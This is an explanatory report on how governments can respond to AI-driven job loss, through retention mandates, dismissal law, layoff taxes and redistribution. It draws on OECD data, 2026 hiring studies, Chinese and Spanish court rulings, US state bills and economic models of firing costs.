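# Protecting jobs or redistributing income: policy responses to AI automation compared

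## What retention mandates and redistribution are

When artificial intelligence (AI) can do work that an employer now pays a person to do, a government can broadly either protect the job or redistribute part of the gains. A retention mandate is a legal or contractual duty on an employer to keep, redeploy or retrain workers whose tasks a machine can do. A weaker form of protection makes dismissal slow and expensive. Redistribution moves income to people whether or not they keep their jobs, through taxes and transfers such as cash payments, or through public ownership of assets such as shares in the companies that profit. Most rich countries already do some of both. Dismissal law and unemployment benefits are decades older than today's AI, so much of the evidence about them comes from recessions, plant closures and earlier machines.

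### One job under each response

Take a claims handler at an insurance company who earns 3,000 a month. An AI system can process the same claims for 500 a month. (All the figures in this example are invented.)

Under a retention mandate, she keeps her 3,000 a month. The insurer may install the system but has to find her other work. If the best task available is worth 1,800 a month to the insurer, it gains 1,300 a month from AI after paying 500 for the system, compared with 2,500 if it had dismissed her. The state still collects her income tax and pays her nothing. If the insurer has no useful task for her, installing the system would lose it 500 a month, so it has no reason to buy it.

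Under redistribution, the insurer dismisses her and pays tax on its higher profit. At a rate of 25%, the state collects 625 a month. If unemployment benefit replaces 60% of her old wage, the state pays her 1,800 a month and also loses her income tax. The tax on this insurer's gain covers about a third of her benefit, so tax revenue can cover the full cost only if she is out of work briefly or the state taxes much more than this one gain. If she finds a job at 2,400 a month after six months, she will have lost 7,200 by then and will still earn 600 a month less than before.

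The two policies are harder to rank by output. With redeployment, she produces an extra 1,800 a month immediately. With dismissal, she produces nothing for six months and then 2,400 a month, if her new wage is a fair measure of what she produces. Total output under dismissal catches up after two years and is higher from then on. A longer search or a worse second job would delay that point or prevent it, and much of the dispute between the two camps is about how long searches last and how well the second jobs pay.

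### Tying the worker to the job

Employment protection legislation (EPL) governs dismissal through rules on notice, grounds, procedure and severance. These rules range from banning dismissal outright to delaying it briefly.

The strongest retention mandate is an outright ban on dismissals. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Türkiye banned dismissals and Italy banned those made for economic reasons. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, keeps an index of dismissal law. Its *Recent trends in employment protection legislation* attributes a spike in the index's 2021 average to the two bans.

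The next type of mandate is a duty to redeploy, which lets the employer dismiss a worker only after looking for another post in the firm and, in some versions, offering training for it. Other mandates require the employer to get someone else's approval before dismissing a worker. Georgieff (2026), in a longer OECD chapter also titled *Recent trends in employment protection legislation*, names Austria and the Netherlands as countries where this applies to every dismissal. The works council gives approval in Austria, and the public employment service or a sub-district court gives it in the Netherlands.

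Severance and notice requirements let employers decide whether to dismiss workers but make dismissal more expensive. Severance is a lump sum paid to the worker on leaving, and notice is a period of continued employment between the announcement and the exit. For a worker with four years in the job, Georgieff gives OECD averages of 1.3 months' notice and 1.1 months' severance pay. Country figures range from nothing in the United States to six months of pay in Türkiye. Notice and severance both rise with tenure, and their averages total roughly six and a half months at twenty years.

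Notice and severance pay are small compared with what an employer can save by replacing a worker with a cheap machine. If the claims handler has four years' tenure, they cost her employer 7,200 on average, which the savings from the AI system cover in under three months. The firing cost is everything an employer loses by dismissing a worker, and the larger part of it often comes from procedure, delay and legal risk. An Italian employer who loses an unfair-dismissal case over a permanent worker owes between 6 and 36 months of pay. In New Zealand the worker may get the job back, because since 2019 the law has required an offer of reinstatement where possible and reasonable. When a firm reorganises or closes a whole department, economists use the term restructuring cost for the full cost per affected worker, usually stated in months of pay.

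### Between the two

Some policies combine elements of both approaches. A layoff tax requires employers to pay the state, rather than the worker, for each dismissal. It is meant to make employers take into account the benefits the state will pay and the taxes it will lose. In the example, six months of benefit cost 10,800, and a layoff tax of that size would make the employer cover that cost while still allowing the dismissal. Italy levies such a tax on dismissals of permanent employees. France has had a similar measure since September 2022 in the sectors that rely most on short-term contracts, where firms with more separations than their sector's average pay higher unemployment-insurance contributions.

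Short-time work is a subsidy that lets a firm cut hours without laying off staff, with the state making up part of the lost pay. It suits a slump because the firm can restore the hours when demand recovers. If AI has permanently taken over a task, the hours spent on it will not return, so the subsidy has no natural end.

An automation tax, or robot tax, is a charge on each task or machine that replaces labour. It raises money for transfers and discourages replacement, so it works a little like a retention mandate that applies before anyone faces dismissal.

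### Paying the person

Unemployment benefit is the most familiar of the instruments that follow the person. It replaces part of the old wage for a limited time, usually on condition that the recipient has worked before and is looking for work now. Wage insurance starts when the search ends: it makes up part of the difference when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. A scheme covering half the loss would pay the claims handler 300 a month on top of her new 2,400. (Displacement here means losing a job because the employer no longer needs a person to do the work.)

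A basic income is a regular cash payment to everyone, with no requirement to work or look for work. Under a public equity scheme, the public owns shares in firms, directly or through a fund, and receives the returns. This income rises with profits, which makes the scheme attractive if AI shifts earnings from wages to capital, but it also falls when profits fall.

Governments can also combine easy dismissal with generous unemployment benefits and active help moving into new work. This approach, called flexicurity, is associated mainly with Denmark.

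### How the OECD scores dismissal law

Studies that compare countries nearly always measure EPL with the OECD's index, so it matters what goes into it. OECD staff read statutes, collective agreements and case law themselves and take advice from national officials and experts, according to the OECD's description of the method. They then score each rule from 0 (least restrictive) to 6 (most). The latest edition covers 36 countries as of 1 January 2025. For individual dismissals of permanent staff, four categories count equally:

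| Category | Items | Weight of each item |
|---|---|---|
| Procedure | Notification; delay before notice can start | 1/8 |
| Notice and severance | Notice at 9 months, 4 years and 20 years of tenure | 1/28 |
| | Severance at the same three tenures | 1/21 |
| Unfair-dismissal rules | Definition; probation period; compensation; reinstatement | 1/16 |
| Enforcement | Time limit for claims; burden of proof; advance approval; access to benefits after an agreed exit | 1/16 |

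Severance counts for more than notice because workers can still produce something during their notice period. A separate score for collective dismissals averages the rules for dismissing 10, 45 and 120 workers within a month. The overall index gives 5/7 of the weight to individual dismissals and 2/7 to collective ones. All the common-law countries, including the United States and the United Kingdom, fall in the lower half of the ranking, and 13 of the 21 civil-law members of the European Union fall in the upper half.

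The index measures retention mandates only roughly. A duty to redeploy widens the definition of unfair dismissal, but that item can change a country's individual-dismissal score by at most 0.375 points out of six. Two countries can have the same score even if only one requires employers to look for another post before dismissing a worker. The OECD also leaves out access to labour courts and the length of proceedings, because comparable data are lacking and because slow courts can discourage workers from suing as well as employers from dismissing. A correlation between the index and an outcome is therefore evidence about dismissal rules in general, and only weak evidence about a duty to keep workers whom AI could replace.

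### Three yardsticks

The two responses can do well or badly on productivity, on speed of adoption and on the welfare of workers.

Productivity is output relative to the inputs used to produce it. Economists often use total factor productivity, which is output after allowing for the amounts of labour and capital used. A firm's productivity and the economy's can diverge. When an insurer replaces a claims handler with AI, its output per worker rises whether she moves to a better job or remains out of work.

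Speed of adoption means how soon and how widely firms use AI. Georgieff cites industry-level studies that link strict dismissal law with less adoption of technology. Faster adoption is not necessarily better, since a slower pace may give people time to move to other jobs.

Worker welfare includes income, time out of work, health and whatever a job provides besides pay. A policy's effect on it also depends on which workers are counted. A rule that protects current claims handlers may not help, or may even harm, people who want to become one.

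### AI and jobs in 2026

The most quoted number on AI and job loss comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a US firm that helps laid-off staff find work and counts the job cuts employers announce. Employers cited AI for 142,393 cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, or 21% of the total, up from 54,694 a year earlier (Giella, 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*). Total announced cuts for the same period fell 41% from a year earlier, to 692,510 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). Excluding AI cuts, the total roughly halved, from about 1.12 million to 550,000, so AI's share would have risen considerably even if the number of AI cuts had not.

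There are good reasons to be cautious about these attributions. They record the reasons employers choose to give, and "AI" sounds better to investors than weak sales. Economists at the French Treasury (DG Trésor) warn that AI adoption is sometimes a pretext that hides other motives for redundancies. The announcements are also plans, some of them distant. Procter & Gamble's, from November, is to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. Employers may also not cite AI when a regulator asks. New York began asking in 2025 whether AI was behind a mass layoff, and Giella reports that no employer's notice cited it in the following year. Employers may have under-reported AI's role in those notices or overstated it in their press releases, and neither source is enough to establish which.

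Payroll records show changes in employment without relying on stated motives. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million US employees a month up to June 2026 and sorted occupations into fifths by how far AI could do their tasks. It found no widespread displacement. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, employment grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth. But the number of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths and grew by about 10% in the other three. This left the exposed group 19% below where it would be had it kept pace with young workers in the other occupations. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

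The gap came from hiring. The drop in separation rates was no smaller in highly exposed occupations than in the least exposed ones, whereas separations should have risen if employers were dismissing young staff because of AI. Using US government records, *You're (not) Hired* (Tucker, 2026) similarly found that fewer hires were the main cause of falling employment among 22- to 24-year-olds in the most exposed industries.

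It is still unclear whether AI is the cause. Iscenko and Millet (2026) examined an earlier version of the payroll study and called that diagnosis flawed. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors call their own results descriptive. When they allow for the share of graduates in each occupation, the gap between the most and least exposed fifths shrinks from 18 percentage points to 9, and some of the divergence predates ChatGPT. As evidence for an AI effect, the gap has kept widening since interest rates peaked, and it is concentrated where people use AI to replace tasks rather than to assist with them.

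French data show a similar pattern. The Banque de France's *Generative AI*, from October 2026, found that permanent hires of young people fell more in exposed occupations, while firms that use AI intensively had no discernible fall in total headcount relative to others. Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* reports that, for ages 21 to 29, hires fell 28% in the most exposed occupations and 7.5% in the least exposed, while endings of permanent contracts fell 23% and 6% respectively. France has fairly strict dismissal law and the United States has very little, so high firing costs probably don't explain why employers adjust through hiring.

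If AI reduces hiring, rules on dismissal do not protect the people affected. An insurer that stops recruiting claims handlers and lets the department shrink as people retire or resign breaks no ban and owes no severance. The 23-year-old it would have hired in 2022 never gets a job there for the rules to protect. Stricter rules could even make it harder for her to find work, if employers hesitate to hire people they may be unable to dismiss. She would also not qualify for some forms of redistribution. Unemployment benefit usually requires a work record, and wage insurance requires an old wage to compare with the new one. She would receive a basic income or a dividend from a public equity scheme. However, attrition can shrink a workforce only as fast as staff leave. The French figures show young people leaving exposed jobs less often, and an employer who wants to shrink faster has to start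 dismissing staff.

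## Laws, court rulings and bills that limit dismissal for AI

On 28 April 2026, the Intermediate People's Court of Hangzhou, China, published a ruling against a company that had dismissed a man after language models took over his job. It is the best-known legal defeat for an employer who dismissed someone because of AI. The court's decision was narrower than the general ban on replacing workers with AI that news reports described. Most American bills on the subject would require less of employers than Chinese or European law already does.

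### Zhou's case in Hangzhou

The court gave only the worker's surname, Zhou. He joined the company in November 2022 as a quality assurance supervisor at 25,000 yuan (about $3,640) a month. He matched users' queries with large language models and filtered out illegal or privacy-violating content, according to the Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026). When language models took over this work, the company offered him a lower-level post at 15,000 yuan a month, a 40% pay cut. When he refused, the company ended his contract, citing restructuring and reduced staffing needs, and offered him 311,695 yuan in compensation.

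Zhou wanted more and went to arbitration, which China requires before any lawsuit in a labour dispute. The panel ruled the dismissal unlawful and supported his claim. In August 2025 the company took the dispute to the Yuhang District Court. It lost there and again on appeal to the Intermediate Court.

Chinese employers need a legal ground to end a contract, such as agreement, misconduct or incompetence, as Caixin's *Chinese Courts Rule Companies Cannot Fire Workers Simply to Replace Them* (2026) explains. Another ground is a "major change in the objective circumstances" behind the contract that makes the contract impossible to perform. The judges had to decide whether replacement by AI is such a change. They held that the phrase typically covers events such as a relocation or a merger, whereas the company had adopted AI as a matter of strategy. They found no proof that the contract had become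 impossible to perform. They also held that a post with such a large pay cut was not a reasonable reassignment. It is unclear how they would have ruled if the company had offered him a smaller pay cut, say to 23,000 yuan.

Some public statements went further than the decision. *Chinese court rules firms can't lay off workers on AI grounds* (Swezey, 2026) reports a separate court statement that companies cannot unilaterally lay off staff or cut their pay because of technological progress. According to *Chinese Court Sets Limits on AI-Driven Firings* (Jungco, 2026), Judge Shi Guoqiang said he did not believe AI could yet substantially replace human workers. His remark seems at odds with the facts, since AI had taken over Zhou's work. The legal reasoning does not depend on the remark, however, because adopting AI is a business choice no matter how capable AI becomes.

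Sixth Tone's *AI Took His Job. A Chinese Court Awarded Him $38,000* reports that the court ordered the company to pay Zhou more than 260,000 yuan, about ten months of his old salary. ACS, the Australian Computer Society, calls the award "extra compensation", which suggests that it came on top of the 311,695 yuan the company had already offered. If so, the dismissal cost the company about 23 months of Zhou's old salary. Otherwise Zhou won less than he had turned down, which would be strange after three rulings in his favour.

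On either reading, the ruling works as a firing cost. The company saves 25,000 yuan a month in wages. Excluding the cost of the AI, those savings cover the award in under eleven months, and both sums together in just under two years. Chinese law lets an unlawfully dismissed worker ask for the job back if the contract can still be performed, but Zhou asked for compensation. An employer who expects workers to do the same can treat the award as part of the cost of automating.

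### Liu's case in Beijing, and what Chinese law still allows

A Beijing employer had already lost a similar case. The employee, Liu, had collected map data by hand since July 2009. In early 2024 his employer switched to automated collection with AI and abolished his department, and late that year it dismissed him, citing changed circumstances. He won in arbitration, in court and on appeal, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). The city's labour bureau published the case in December 2025 as one of ten typical disputes of the year.

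Under guidance from Beijing's tribunals, a change counts as major only if the two sides could not have foreseen it when they signed the contract and it lies outside the employer's normal control of its business, as a natural disaster does. Liu's employer chose to introduce AI to keep up with its market. The tribunal reasoned that some job losses were foreseeable, and that by dismissing Liu the employer was passing an ordinary business risk on to him. The employer also could not show that it had tried to agree new terms with him, whereas Zhou's company had at least offered another post.

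Liu claimed double the statutory severance. Severance in China rises with years of service, so this remedy costs an employer far more for an employee of fifteen years than for a recent hire. This difference gives firms a reason to automate the jobs of newer staff first.

Courts elsewhere in China do not have to follow either case, although the authorities publish such cases to guide later decisions. Le Recul's *En Chine, licencier un salarié remplacé par l'IA est illégal* mentions a third ruling in Guangzhou to the same effect.

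Employers still have lawful ways to cut jobs. Article 36 of the Labour Contract Law lets the two sides end a contract by agreement, usually for a payment. Article 41 allows redundancies of at least 20 people or a tenth of the workforce on several grounds, including major technological innovation. The employer must first try changing the contracts, then explain the plan to the union or staff 30 days ahead and report it to the labour authority. A company that automates a department of 50 can therefore use Article 41, which Zhou's employer could not do if it was replacing only him. The two rulings make it harder to replace people one at a time but probably do less to prevent mass layoffs.

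### Automation as a ground for dismissal in Europe

Employers in Europe can generally cite automation as a reason for dismissing workers, but the law regulates how they carry out the dismissal and what they must try first.

The European Union's directive on collective redundancies sets a minimum procedure for large job cuts. In a workplace of 300 or more workers, for example, it can apply once the employer plans 30 dismissals within 30 days. The employer has to consult the workers' representatives on ways to avoid or reduce the cuts and on redeployment and retraining, though the directive gives them no veto. It also has to notify a public authority, and the dismissals normally cannot take effect until 30 days after that notification.

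French and Chinese law on dismissal for technological change are closer than Le Recul suggests when it presents them as exact opposites. French law expressly lists technological change among the economic grounds for dismissal, but China's Article 41 also names technological innovation. A French employer can dismiss a worker only after making every effort to train and adapt her and failing to find her another post in the company or its French group. That post must be of the same category with equivalent pay unless she expressly agrees to a lower one, so a French worker in Zhou's position could also have refused the 15,000 yuan offer.

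Of the rules described here, Germany's Protection Against Dismissal Act comes closest to a true retention mandate. Employers who dismiss workers on business grounds must show "urgent operational requirements". Judges check whether the employer really carried out the automation and did not act arbitrarily, but not whether automating was wise. They also check whether the worker could fill another post in the enterprise, if necessary after reasonable retraining. If so, the dismissal is void and the worker legally keeps the job, although many such disputes end in a settlement.

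In both countries the duty covers only vacant posts, so the insurer in the earlier example would not have to create the task worth 1,800 a month for its claims handler. If AI is eliminating jobs in several departments at once and the firm has stopped hiring, it may have no vacancy to offer her.

Spanish judges have ruled directly on replacing workers with software. Spanish law allows dismissal on technical grounds when the "means or instruments of production" change. Severance for such a dismissal is 20 days' pay per year of service, capped at 12 months' pay, which is less than a worker receives for an unfair dismissal.

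The Juzgado de lo Social n.º 10 de Las Palmas de Gran Canaria ruled in *Sentencia 470/2019* (2019) that a hotel group had unfairly dismissed an accounts clerk with 12 years' service. The group had bought a program that chased and reconciled payments overnight and at weekends. When the clerk was dismissed, the program handled the 7 biggest of some 500 clients. The judge reasoned that the program had replaced the worker herself, unlike a move from film to digital cameras, which changes an instrument. He held that competitiveness alone could not justify using the cheaper form of dismissal. This reading is generous to the worker, because the statute's definition of technical grounds does not require the firm to be in difficulty, and the judge himself accepted that company profits had no bearing on those grounds.

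A higher court has upheld an AI-related dismissal by a company that had made losses. In May 2024, the translation company dismissed an employee who had worked there for 17 years, after its sales had kept falling. L&E Global's *Spain* (2026) reports that the High Court of Castile and León accepted in September 2025 that machine translation and AI had changed the market. The court accepted AI as part of the explanation for proven losses, whereas the employer in the Las Palmas case was profitable and had cited AI as a way to save money.

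The most detailed of the Spanish rulings is *Sentencia 252/2026* (2026), issued by the Tribunal de Instancia de Bilbao in July 2026. A maker of industrial furnaces had dismissed a draughtsman, and in its letter to him it compared the cost of three software licences, 4,725 euros a year in total, with his salary of 29,871 euros. The judge did not dispute that a firm may automate drawing, but she found that this one had not shown that it had done so. A colleague had taken the training but never worked with the tool. The company's technical report dated from June 2026, seven months after the dismissal. An internal document from August 2025 gave "characteristics and attitudes" as a reason for dismissing the workers concerned.

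The company could either reinstate the draughtsman with back pay or pay him 12,330.56 euros, about five months' salary. It had already paid him more than half of that as severance, so the second option would cost it another 5,877.71 euros. By the company's own figures, the software would save that much in three months. The ruling can be appealed, and Beltran (2026), in *Inteligencia artificial y reestructuraciones de plantilla*, thinks it is too early to tell whether many more such disputes will follow.

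### American laws and bills

In the United States, most employers can dismiss a worker for any lawful reason, so legislators have mainly built on the rules for mass layoffs. The federal Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act requires employers with at least 100 staff to give 60 days' notice of a plant closing or mass layoff. Many states have their own versions.

California's SB 951, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026 and which takes effect in July 2027, adds information about AI to the state's layoff notices. It applies when AI or other automation "wholly or substantially" causes the displacement, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026). The law does not change the size of layoff that triggers a notice, the 60-day notice period or the penalties, the employment law firm Littler notes in *California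 Amends its WARN Act (Again)*. The state's employment department must publish a quarterly summary of technological displacement. Since October 2026, Connecticut has also required employers to address AI's role in their layoff notices, Giella reports.

New York's legislature went further in June 2026 and passed the AI Labor Information Act. Firms with more than 50 employees, and all publicly traded ones, would have to report each year how many people they had displaced or hired because of AI, how many had their hours changed and how many positions they had left unfilled. Firms that fail to report could face penalties of $500 a day, according to the National Law Review's *New York Bill Could Create the Nation's First System* (2026). The count of unfilled positions matters because the clearest changes in employment so far have come through hiring, which layoff notices don't cover. Governor Kathy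 Hochul has until the end of the year to act on the bill and had not signed it by 4 September, when a local news site published *New York lawmakers push Hochul to act on AI workforce legislation* (2026).

An earlier version of the bill included a tax on companies that replaced workers with AI. Its sponsor, Senator Michelle Hinchey, removed the tax because she had no clear answer about where the money would go. Two other proposals for displacement taxes, one also in New York and one in Mississippi, stalled in 2026, according to MultiState's *AI Workforce Protection Bills Emerge as States Weigh Job Displacement Risks*. The Mississippi proposal would have charged employers with more than 50 staff up to $10,000 for each position lost to AI.

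New Jersey's A 5316/S 4458 would require employers to give 90 days' notice before laying off 25 or more people because of AI. The penalty would be up to $3,000 per worker, which is less than 90 days' wages in almost any full-time job, so it would not make a firm wait on its own. The laid-off workers would get 26 extra weeks of unemployment benefit. The bill also offers a tax credit of up to $750,000 to employers who adopt AI and maintain their headcount. Because the credit depends on headcount, a firm could presumably claim it while replacing its claims handlers with software engineers. Some of the money would also go to firms that never meant to cut staff. *Zwicker pitches AI jobs bill* (Bergeron, 2026) reported that the bill's sponsor was still promoting it in late September.

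Of the American bills, only Minnesota's HF 4369/SF 4576 would make employers keep people on. Workers displaced by AI would get 90 days of transitional employment on full wages, with access to retraining, which would work much like a long notice period. For the claims handler on 3,000 a month, the 90 days would cost the insurer at most 9,000, which its savings from AI would cover in under four months.

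GovAI's *How Congress Is Approaching AI's Labor Market Impacts* counts six federal bills on AI and work between March 2025 and March 2026. Their two priorities are better data and training. Under one of them, the AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, big companies and federal agencies would have to tell the Department of Labor about layoffs related to AI. Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley introduced it in 2025, and three House members introduced their own version on 19 June 2026. It had not become law by early December.

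### Laws on AI that makes the decision

Newsom signed SB 947 on the same day as SB 951, and the two are easy to confuse. SB 947 bars employers from relying solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If an employer relies mainly on such a system, a human has to corroborate the decision with other relevant information. The headline *California's new law bans companies from relying on AI to fire workers* (Dent, 2026) is accurate, but a hurried reader could mistake the law for a ban on replacing workers with AI.

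SB 947 regulates who decides to dismiss a worker, whatever the reason. It allows a manager to personally choose to replace 50 claims handlers with AI, but it doesn't allow a warehouse to let software pick which drivers to dismiss in a slump, even though no machine will replace those drivers. Laws of this kind may prevent arbitrary dismissals, but they don't protect jobs that AI can do.

### What the measures oblige employers to do

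| Obligation | Measure | Latest status found |
|---|---|---|
| State AI's role in a layoff notice | New York's notice form | In use since 2025 |
| | Connecticut Public Act 26-15 | In force since October 2026 |
| | California SB 951 | Signed; in force from July 2027 |
| | Pennsylvania HB 2669, Illinois SB 3571 | Bills, August 2026 |
| Report AI's effect on jobs to the government | New York S 8706/A 9581 | Passed; unsigned on 4 September 2026 |
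| | Federal AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act | Bill, December 2026 |
| Give 90 days' notice | New Jersey A 5316/S 4458 | Bill, September 2026 |
| Employ the worker for 90 more days | Minnesota HF 4369/SF 4576 | Bill, August 2026 |
| Pay a tax for displacing workers | New York A 3719, Mississippi HB 1810 | Stalled in 2026 |

Commentators often say that most measures on AI and jobs require disclosure or notice and few require employers to retain workers, which is true of the United States. Eight of the eleven measures in the table mainly require disclosure or notice, as do all three that governments have adopted. Only Minnesota's would require employers to retain workers, for three months.

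The claim does not hold in France, Germany or China, where employers already have to look for another job for the worker or offer reasonable new terms before many dismissals. Legislators wrote these duties into general dismissal law long before today's AI, so a list of AI bills leaves them out. Union contracts can add stronger promises.

### Proving that AI caused a dismissal

Nearly all the American measures depend on someone deciding whether AI caused a job loss. This is easy when a chatbot replaces a call centre, but much harder when AI makes each employee faster and the firm then needs fewer of them.

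Suppose an insurer has 100 claims handlers. AI lets each of them process 25% more claims, so 80 could do the same work. In the same year the number of claims falls by 20%, which on its own would also leave work for 80. Together the two changes leave work for 64, so the insurer dismisses 36. AI accounts for 20 of the dismissals if its effect is counted first and 16 if the fall in claims is counted first, and nobody can say which of the 36 people lost their jobs to AI. New York's bill covers displacement due to AI "in whole or in part", so the insurer might report all 36. California's wording is "wholly or substantially", so there the insurer could argue that it had nothing to disclose.

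Critics of the New York bill make much the same point. David Kertai of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, told the National Law Review that firms' reports would be inconsistent because most AI tools raise productivity and do not directly replace labour. GovAI also doubts that layoffs can be reliably attributed to AI. Existing figures differ widely. By July 2026, employers had cited AI or automation in 56% of the 267 layoff events recorded by the tracker SkillSyncer. In a June Gallup poll, 1% of laid-off workers named AI as the main reason. Because the tracker counts companies' announcements and the poll records what individuals believe, both could be accurate without providing a usable estimate of AI's effect.

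Whether employers name AI as the reason for a dismissal also depends on the consequences. Under the Mississippi bill, naming AI would have cost an employer up to $10,000 per position. In China, an employer that names AI can lose the case, so a well-advised one will cite something else or negotiate an exit. In Spain, automation is an accepted ground for dismissal with lower severance, which gives employers a reason to overstate it, as the furnace maker did. American disclosure rules attach no such penalty to naming AI, but employers may still prefer to avoid the publicity, which may help explain why AI was missing from New York's notices. The employment lawyer Michael Goldfarb told Giella that without clear guidance "a checkbox is only going to be a checkbox".

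A court can test an employer's account against other evidence, which a reporting form does not allow. The Bilbao judge needed witnesses, dated documents and the company's internal notes to settle the case of one draughtsman, eight months after he lost his job. A labour department that receives thousands of annual reports cannot examine each one that closely. Positions that firms leave unfilled would be the hardest to check, because no dismissed worker can dispute the employer's account.

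## Theory: what firing costs do to hiring, dismissal and investment in AI

The courts in Hangzhou, Las Palmas and Bilbao ruled on dismissals that had already happened. Firing costs also affect employers' earlier decisions about whether to hire someone and whether to buy a machine that could do her work. Economists study these decisions with models, whose results depend on assumptions that may not hold for AI. Some of the models below give opposite results because their assumptions about wages or the entry of new firms differ.

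### When severance pay changes nothing

In theory, severance pay may have no effect on employment. An employer that must pay a worker on dismissal can offer her a lower starting wage to make up for it, an argument associated with Lazear's *Job Security Provisions and Employment* (1990). Suppose the law sets severance at 20,000 and both sides see a one-in-four chance of dismissal. The expected payment is 5,000, so the employer pays her 5,000 less in her first year (ignoring interest). On average, both end up where they would have been without the law, so the employer has no reason to hire fewer people.

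The law need not prevent dismissals either. Suppose the worker's output later falls short of her wages by 10,000 in total, and moving to another job would cost her 4,000. The employer won't pay 20,000 to dismiss her when keeping her would lose only 10,000. But she would agree to leave for any payment above 4,000, so both gain if they settle on, say, 7,000.

These deals need conditions that real labour markets often lack. The employer must be able to cut starting pay, which a minimum wage or a collective agreement may forbid. The worker must be able to live on less at first, or to borrow, and must trust that the employer will still have the money years later. Lazear concluded that unless the market works perfectly, severance rules help people with jobs keep them and make it harder for others to get one. In his European data, severance requirements appeared to reduce employment.

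The argument also fails for money that goes to anyone other than the worker. If a dismissal costs the employer 20,000 in legal fees and fines, a lower starting wage only shifts that loss to the worker. Garibaldi and Violante (2005), in *The Employment Effects of Severance Payments with Wage Rigidities*, call this the tax part of the firing cost and the money that reaches the worker the transfer part. They estimated both for an Italian blue-collar worker with eight years' tenure who won an unfair-dismissal case after a year in court. Under the rules of the time, the employer paid 41 months' wages, of which 27 went to the worker and 14 to legal costs, penalties and social contributions.

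About half of such disputes ended in a settlement, however, and by their estimate a settlement cost 17 months' wages, all of which went to the worker. Across all outcomes, including cases the employer won, the expected cost of a dismissal was about 19 months' wages, and 81% of it was a transfer. Lower starting pay could therefore offset most of the firing cost in Italy, if starting pay could fall.

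Garibaldi and Violante then worked out how severance pay affects unemployment when wages are rigid. If only established workers' wages are rigid, severance pay reduces unemployment, because it prevents some dismissals while newcomers' pay can still adjust. If newcomers' wages are rigid, it can increase unemployment. When a union sets wages for everyone, including newcomers, more severance pay always increases unemployment in their model. Data on 17 OECD countries from 1960 to 2000 fit this last prediction, with strict employment protection going with higher unemployment where wage bargaining was centralised.

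### Fewer dismissals and fewer hires

Many models ignore the transfer part and treat the whole firing cost as a tax. Bentolila and Bertola (1990), in *Firing Costs and Labour Demand*, modelled how a firm facing uncertain demand would adjust its workforce under such a tax. They found that firing costs reduce dismissals more than they reduce hiring, and slightly raise the firm's average employment in the long run.

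Firing costs discourage dismissal more than hiring because an employer dismissing someone pays them now, while an employer hiring someone may pay them later or never. Suppose dismissing a worker costs 30,000. An employer deciding whether to dismiss someone today faces the full amount. For an employer deciding whether to hire, with an even chance of a dismissal in five years and a discount rate of 10%, the expected cost is worth about 9,300 today. The chance of dismissal also depends on how often staff leave by themselves, because an employer pays nothing when a worker resigns. Bentolila and Bertola argued that lower attrition after the first oil shock, together with high firing costs and slower, less certain growth, could explain some of what happened to employment in Europe's largest countries.

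AI could make the effect on hiring much larger. An insurer that is 90% sure software will take over claims handling within two years would count the same firing cost as about 22,300 when deciding whether to hire a claims handler. So the finding that firing costs slightly raise employment may not hold for occupations that employers expect to automate soon.

It also leaves out new firms. Hopenhayn and Rogerson (1993), in *Job Turnover and Policy Evaluation*, modelled a whole economy in which some firms grow while others shrink, and fitted it to data on individual firms. In their model, a tax of one year's wages on each job destroyed reduces total employment by about 2.5% and lowers welfare by the equivalent of more than 2% of consumption. Firms that should shrink keep workers whom growing firms could use better, and growing firms hire cautiously because they may have to shrink later.

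Hopenhayn and Rogerson took each firm's productivity as given. Mukoyama and Osotimehin (2018), in *Barriers to Reallocation and Economic Growth*, extended their model so that firms can invest in better products, and fitted it to US data. They mainly tested a tax of 3.6 months' wages. In a World Bank dataset, this is the median severance payment for a retail worker with ten years' tenure.

| Firing tax per dismissal | Annual growth of output | Employment | Output per worker | Jobs destroyed per year |
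|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.48% | 100 | 100 | 17.0% |
| 3.6 months' wages | 1.39% | 98.8 | 99.3 | 4.7% |
| 1 year's wages | 1.28% | 98.1 | 98.3 | 3.1% |
| 2 years' wages | 1.16% | 99.5 | 97.0 | 1.8% |

Employment falls and then partly recovers as the firing tax rises, so whether a higher tax raises or lowers employment depends on how high the tax already is. Productivity and growth fall throughout. Mukoyama and Osotimehin estimate that, with a tax of 3.6 months' wages, slower growth hurts consumers as much as a permanent 1.6% cut in consumption would, while the lower level of output hurts them as much as a 0.9% cut.

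The tax's effect on growth depends on who innovates. The tax discourages new firms, which expect lower profits, but existing firms innovate more. Some do so because a better product would let them avoid shrinking and paying the tax, and all of them face less danger from newcomers. In the US calibration, newcomers account for two-thirds of productivity growth, so the tax lowers growth overall. When Mukoyama and Osotimehin held the rate of entry fixed, growth stayed at 1.48%, and they note that a firing tax could raise growth in an economy where newcomers matter little. For AI, the equivalent question, which the model does not cover, is whether most of the gains will come from new companies that organise their work around it or from existing companies that install it.

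Mukoyama and Osotimehin's welfare figures also omit the main benefit of job protection, which is that it protects individual households from losing their income. They model all households as a single consumer who owns all the firms and gets the tax revenue back, so no household can lose its income while others keep theirs.

### The same AI system at two restructuring costs

The example of a single job shows how a firing cost can stop a profitable investment. The employee earns 50,000 a year, and an AI system could do the work. The system would cost 40,000 to install and would save the employer 30,000 a year for five years, after running costs. At a discount rate of 10%, those savings are worth about 113,700 today, so the employer would gain about 73,700 before any restructuring cost.

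The firm must also pay the restructuring cost. If that is 7 months' pay, or about 29,200, the firm replaces the worker and gains about 44,600. If it is 31 months' pay, or about 129,200, replacing her would lose the firm about 55,400. The example is invented, but estimates of this cost for real countries differ by about as much. The firm breaks even at just under 18 months' pay.

The firm with the higher cost can still install AI in posts that fall vacant. If 8% of staff leave each year, it would automate 8 posts in a department of 100 in the first year and 34 by the end of the fifth. The firm facing a cost of 7 months' pay could automate all 100 in the first year.

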